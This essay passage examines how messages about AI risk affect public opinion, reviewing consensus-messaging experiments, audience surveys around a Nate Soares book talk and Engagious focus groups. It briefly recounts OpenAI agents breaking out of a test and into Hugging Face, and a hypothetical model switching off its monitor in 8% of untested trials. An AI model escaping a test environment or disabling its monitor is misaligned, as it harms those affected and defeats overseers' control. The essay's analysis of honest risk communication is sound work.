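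A persuasive message is not necessarily true. Messaging about jobs came first in the test, although evidence up to late 2025 showed no effect of AI on overall employment.

### A consensus about benefits

Messages about agreement among climate scientists change what people think scientists believe much more than they change support for action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested similar messages about socially beneficial AI in two preregistered experiments. The messages indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it. They made people think that more scientists agreed, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope.

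An indirect effect combines several steps. Suppose a message raises a reader's estimate of agreement among scientists by 10 percentage points, and each extra 10 points is associated with 0.2 points more support on a seven-point scale. The indirect effect is 0.2 points. As in Orchinik's climate experiment, only who reads the message is random, so the later steps rest partly on correlation. For example, optimistic people might both assume that scientists agree and support more research, even if one doesn't cause the other.

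The route also depended on how confident people were that scientists could work together effectively. Hope mattered more when confidence was high, and beliefs about AI mattered more when it was low.

This evidence doesn't show how people would respond to a consensus message about danger. Such a message would probably produce fear rather than hope, and fear might make people support safety research, oppose all AI research or stop listening. The aims differ too, since someone who warns of a danger may want less AI development, not more. AI researchers also have no consensus on the risk of extinction that such a message could report.

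No published experiment appears to have varied what people are told about expert agreement on AI risk itself. A good one could use only true statements. One group might read that 51% of researchers in a survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and another that only 3.4% in a different survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. A third group could read both figures and an explanation of why they are compatible. The difference between the first two groups would show how much a communicator can influence people by choosing which accurate figure to quote.

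### A lecture and some focus groups

Evidence about longer messages is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

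About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because respondents chose from wide bands. More than half chose the same band both times.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
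|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates changed most, and their confidence in those estimates also rose most. The self-described experts, of whom there were only two, moved slightly the other way. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. Another possible explanation is that people who already know a debate have less to learn from an hour of it.

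The study had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its members were unlike the public. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the surveys were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and we don't know whether they were less convinced. The speaker was also an author of the study. The study shows that an audience's answers can change over an evening, but not how much of the change came from good arguments, how long it lasted or whether a sceptical speaker would have moved the same newcomers just as far the other way.

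Focus groups can suggest why a message fails. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they reacted to each part. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

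In August Engagious used the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in place of the three executives. Most participants had not heard the story, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that it had "a sizable persuasive effect". This fits the evidence that Americans doubt the motives of AI scientists more than their competence, since listeners don't have to trust an executive to be persuaded by an incident.

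But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random. Between the rounds, it also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. It does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research. The break-in may be what persuaded people, but a fair test would assign them at random to scripts that differed only in that passage.

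### Informing without persuading

Most of these researchers counted a message as successful if it moved people in one direction. Someone who wants to inform people needs a different measure, because an accurate message should move people towards the evidence whether they start above or below it. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical safety tester, tells an audience that her model switched off its monitor in 8% of the trials that contained no signs of a test. Listeners should become more worried if they thought this never happened, and less worried if they thought it happened every time.

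By that standard, the Harvard result is somewhat concerning. Newcomers arrived with estimates about as high as everyone else's and several times the typical AI researcher's, and none of them lowered theirs. Soares may be right and the researchers wrong, but a survey of the audience can't settle that. It would have been more useful to ask people afterwards how many AI researchers share his view and what the best objection to it is, because being able to answer both questions would show that they had learned something, whether or not they changed their estimates.

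A researcher can also cite a real incident without overstating what it shows. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can break out of a test and do damage, but not that future systems will kill everyone. People also managed to stop the agents, and a researcher who tells the story because it is vivid should say so.

Because messages about jobs and children succeed, researchers may be tempted to rely on them even when another danger worries them more. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will produce safety testing, audits and whistleblower protection, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. That is a reasonable strategy for a campaign, but a researcher who mainly fears extinction and talks only about children would be hiding her reasons. A legislator who believed her might respond with an age limit for chatbots, the kind of measure at which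 Trippenbach and colleagues warn campaigns could stall. She would do better to say which danger worries her most and explain that the same rule might help with others.

A researcher may not need to frighten people to get them to consider AI rules. In its first round, Engagious found that participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to particular measures. A researcher could explain what an incident report would contain and who would read it, then let listeners decide whether they want one.
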